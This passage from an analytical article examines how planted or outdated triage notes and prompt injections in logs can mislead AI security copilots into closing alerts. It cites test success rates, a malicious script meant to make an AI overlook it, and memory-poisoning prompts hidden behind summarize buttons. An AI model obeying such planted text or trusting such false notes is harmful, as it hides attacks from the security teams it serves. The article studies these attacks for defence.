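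The company can fix this by restricting who can write the notes its agent uses, as Microsoft does with the permissions for its triage agent. Legitimate notes then take longer to add, so the agent may escalate a new backup job for a few nights until its note is added. Wide write access therefore depends on how a company sets up its copilot.

### Persuasive reasons and hidden instructions

When a copilot wrongly closes an alert, it gives a reason that may convince a reviewer, whereas a suppression rule gives none and a tired analyst may write only "benign". In Wilson's experiment, a triage agent's reasoning stayed coherent after one false piece of evidence had changed its verdict. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* warns that summarizers can turn messy evidence into confident prose that analysts trust too much.

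Misleading explanations are much older than copilots, though. 3CX's support staff, for example, gave worried customers a wrong explanation that they believed themselves. A careful reviewer can also test a stated reason. If a copilot cites "the nightly backup on FS-07", the reviewer can look for that backup, whereas an alert hidden by a suppression rule may leave nothing to read. An explanation probably makes reviewers less likely to doubt a closure at a glance, but also lets them disprove it more easily with one check.

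Language models also have trouble separating evidence from instructions, a problem with no close human equivalent. An analyst who finds an order in a log entry knows that it is part of the evidence, but a model may follow it. Emerging Evaluations Project tested this with five small open models that summarized security logs, in 2,250 runs across nine conditions. The researchers inserted log entries containing an instruction that could make the summary direct staff to an attacker's contact address. The instruction succeeded in 16.1 percent of runs.

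The attack succeeded in 60.4 percent of runs when the system had ten log entries and one was malicious. With 50 entries it never succeeded, although the malicious entry reached the model every time. Success rates also varied by model, from 2.4 percent for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. These models are much weaker than those in current copilots, so the percentages may not apply to copilots.

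Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against attackers, told CSO Online that the company had caught a malicious script containing a line meant to make an AI overlook it. The attacker apparently expected an analyst to paste the script into an AI and ask what the script did.

However, a planted note doesn't depend on this weakness. The note about FS-07 makes a false claim about a server, and a model that never confused evidence with instructions could still treat the claim as true. In Canale's simulation, false explanations also worked much better than instructions. Triage notes blur the distinction for people too, because "OK to close" is both a claim that the activity is harmless and permission to close the alert. The team wants its analysts to follow such notes when they are true.

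### One false exception in three forms

The false claim about FS-07 could be a line on a wiki page that an analyst reads, a suppression rule, or a note that a triage agent uses. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though products and companies differ.

| | Wiki line read by an analyst | Suppression rule | Note used by a triage agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write it | Anyone who can edit the page | Usually an administrator or someone who maintains detection rules | Anyone who can edit a source the agent reads, unless the team restricts this |
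| How its scope is set | The analyst interprets the wording | Fixed conditions, which may cover more than intended | The model interprets the wording |
| Whether evidence is weighed | Yes, if the analyst takes the time | No | Yes, but only evidence the agent receives or looks up |
| What trail it leaves | The page's edit history and a ticket, often without a full reason | A record of the rule change, and perhaps a list of hidden alerts | The edit history and a written reason for each closure, and ideally a record of the notes used |

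A triage agent is like an analyst in the first two rows, since many people can write the note and the reader has to interpret it. But like a suppression rule, it can close an alert with no person involved. Unlike a rule, it weighs evidence, and it can leave the best audit trail of the three if the team keeps the right records.

Defenders can also monitor what an exception hides. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for File/Path Exclusions* (2025) recommends watching for new files in excluded folders and checking which programs created them. A SOC could similarly count the closures that rely on each triage note and investigate any sudden increase. This is easier with an agent that records which notes it used than with analysts who may not remember.

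A calculation with invented numbers shows how much write access matters. Suppose an intruder has stolen one staff account, which has a 50 percent chance of being able to edit the wiki and a 5 percent chance of being able to create suppression rules. FS-07 sets off ten alerts. With no exception in place, the usual reader would wrongly close two of them. Nobody reviews hidden alerts, so a rule that hides all ten adds eight missed alerts. The wiki line and the agent keep their values from the first worked example, except in the last row, where the agent closes every alert for which it sees the note.

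| Form | Added closures if planted | Chance the account can plant it | Added closures per stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki line read by an analyst | 1.35 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Suppression rule | 8.0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Note used by a fairly skeptical agent | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Note used by an agent that always believes it | 5.32 | 0.5 | 2.66 |

A suppression rule does the most damage once it is in place, but few stolen accounts can create one. The fairly skeptical agent is about as dangerous as the analyst, so in that case the risk is an old one with a different reader. The agent that always believes the note is about four times as dangerous as the analyst, and it lets anyone who can edit the wiki create something close to a suppression rule.

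If the team lets only 5 percent of accounts write the agent's notes, the last figure falls from 2.66 to 0.27, lower than for any other form in the table. A SOC can therefore largely remove the most dangerous new feature without changing the model. These averages also leave out the clustering of closures, which makes an agent's mistakes more like those of a suppression rule than those of several independent analysts.

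### Planted notes and documentation decay

A triage note can become false without an intruder. Suppose the company moves its nightly backup from BK-02 to a new server and nobody updates the wiki. The old note still lists large transfers from BK-02 as expected, so it can hide a theft as well as a planted note could.

Several experts regard this kind of decay as the more common problem. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at SANS Institute, told CSO Online that companies feed their models old SharePoint folders, outdated manuals and databases that contradict each other. Lee calls this pollution to distinguish it from poisoning. Gary McGraw, founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, says the difference between the two "is simply intent". Darren Williams, founder of the security company BlackFog, sees the problem as a return to security fundamentals, with companies having to protect the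 integrity of their data.

Aminerj, who wrote the article about the attack, took a similar view in the Hacker News thread, calling poisoning "the adversarial extreme of a problem that exists in every large document store". Another user, altruios, argued that the false documents would also have fooled a person who knew nothing about their history, so only the route through AI was new. Aminerj largely agreed but said that scale and automation were new, because a person reading all eight documents would probably notice the contradiction and ask questions, while nobody does that when a system answers hundreds of questions a day.

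That reply is plausible for contradictory documents, though aminerj didn't test human readers. It applies less well to FS-07, because there may be no true note to contradict the planted one.

Intent matters in practice because an intruder writes a planted note to cover a particular attack, while an outdated note covers one only by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a SOC has 200 notes and 20 are outdated. If each outdated note has a 0.1 percent chance of covering an attack in a given month, they cover about 0.02 attacks a month in total. A planted note that always covers its intended attack then does as much harm as the outdated notes do in about 50 months, so planting is the bigger problem only if it happens more than about once in 50 months.

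No case of a planted triage note has been made public, so outdated notes may well be the larger problem for most SOCs. But an intruder who can read the wiki can look for an outdated note and choose a target that fits it. The Kaseya attackers similarly used an exception that already existed.

Checking each note against the job schedule every few months would catch both the outdated note about BK-02 and the false one about FS-07. An expiry date helps with outdated notes, but an intruder who needs only three nights may finish before a planted note expires. Asking the author to confirm the note also works well for outdated notes, but it fails if the intruder controls the author's account.

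McGraw is most concerned about systems taking in their own errors, producing worse ones and taking those in too. In a SOC whose copilot uses past closures as evidence, an outdated note could start this cycle as easily as a planted one.

### What MITRE's categories prove

MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI, *ATLAS* (2026), has separate entries for false content in AI systems, which could suggest that the risk is new. A planted wiki page fits under *RAG Poisoning*, and a false lesson fits under *Memory*, a subtype of *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. A newer entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers false content in a knowledge base or other source that an agent reaches through a tool.

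MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* covers only a fake document hidden inside an ordinary one, which the model mistakes for a separate search result. The plain false sentence about FS-07 doesn't need this trick. One third-party copy of the catalog, insidejob, lists the technique under defense evasion, while another, PromptRiskDB, lists *RAG Poisoning* under persistence, meaning ways for an attacker to keep a foothold. A note that hides a theft from a SOC serves both purposes.

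MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 data, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* is "feasible" and the other entries are "demonstrated".

Memory poisoning has already occurred outside the laboratory, though not to hide an attack from a SOC. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that over 60 days it had found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember those companies as trusted or preferred sources. The companies hid the prompts behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons, and the prompts' success varied by assistant. All of them came from real businesses promoting themselves, which may be why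 MITRE still rates memory poisoning as "demonstrated".

A technique can have its own category and still be a version of something older. Microsoft classifies these attempts under ATLAS's memory entry, but also calls them an old trend with new techniques and compares them to the tricks that websites use to rise in search results.

Even ATLAS includes many old techniques. Its entries for impersonation and for making malicious files look legitimate link to counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalog of attacks. *RAG Poisoning* has no such link, which is weak evidence that MITRE considers it specific to AI. But a false document might still mislead a person in the same way.

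Commercial interests may also influence which categories exist. Zenity worked with MITRE on 14 new techniques and subtechniques for AI agents, including *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. A company that studies attacks on agents benefits if customers see them as a distinct problem, but it is also well placed to describe them, so its involvement doesn't make the category wrong.

A category is useful even if the risk is old. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) argues that teams often overlook risks they have no shared vocabulary for. A SOC that has a name for a poisoned knowledge base is more likely to ask who can edit its wiki before connecting a copilot to it.

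The boundary between the two catalogs is also shifting. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the October release of ATT&CK, which added AI-focused techniques to the general catalog. MITRE's placement of a technique partly reflects how it chooses to organize its catalogs, and neither catalog measures whether a copilot or an analyst is more likely to believe a false note.
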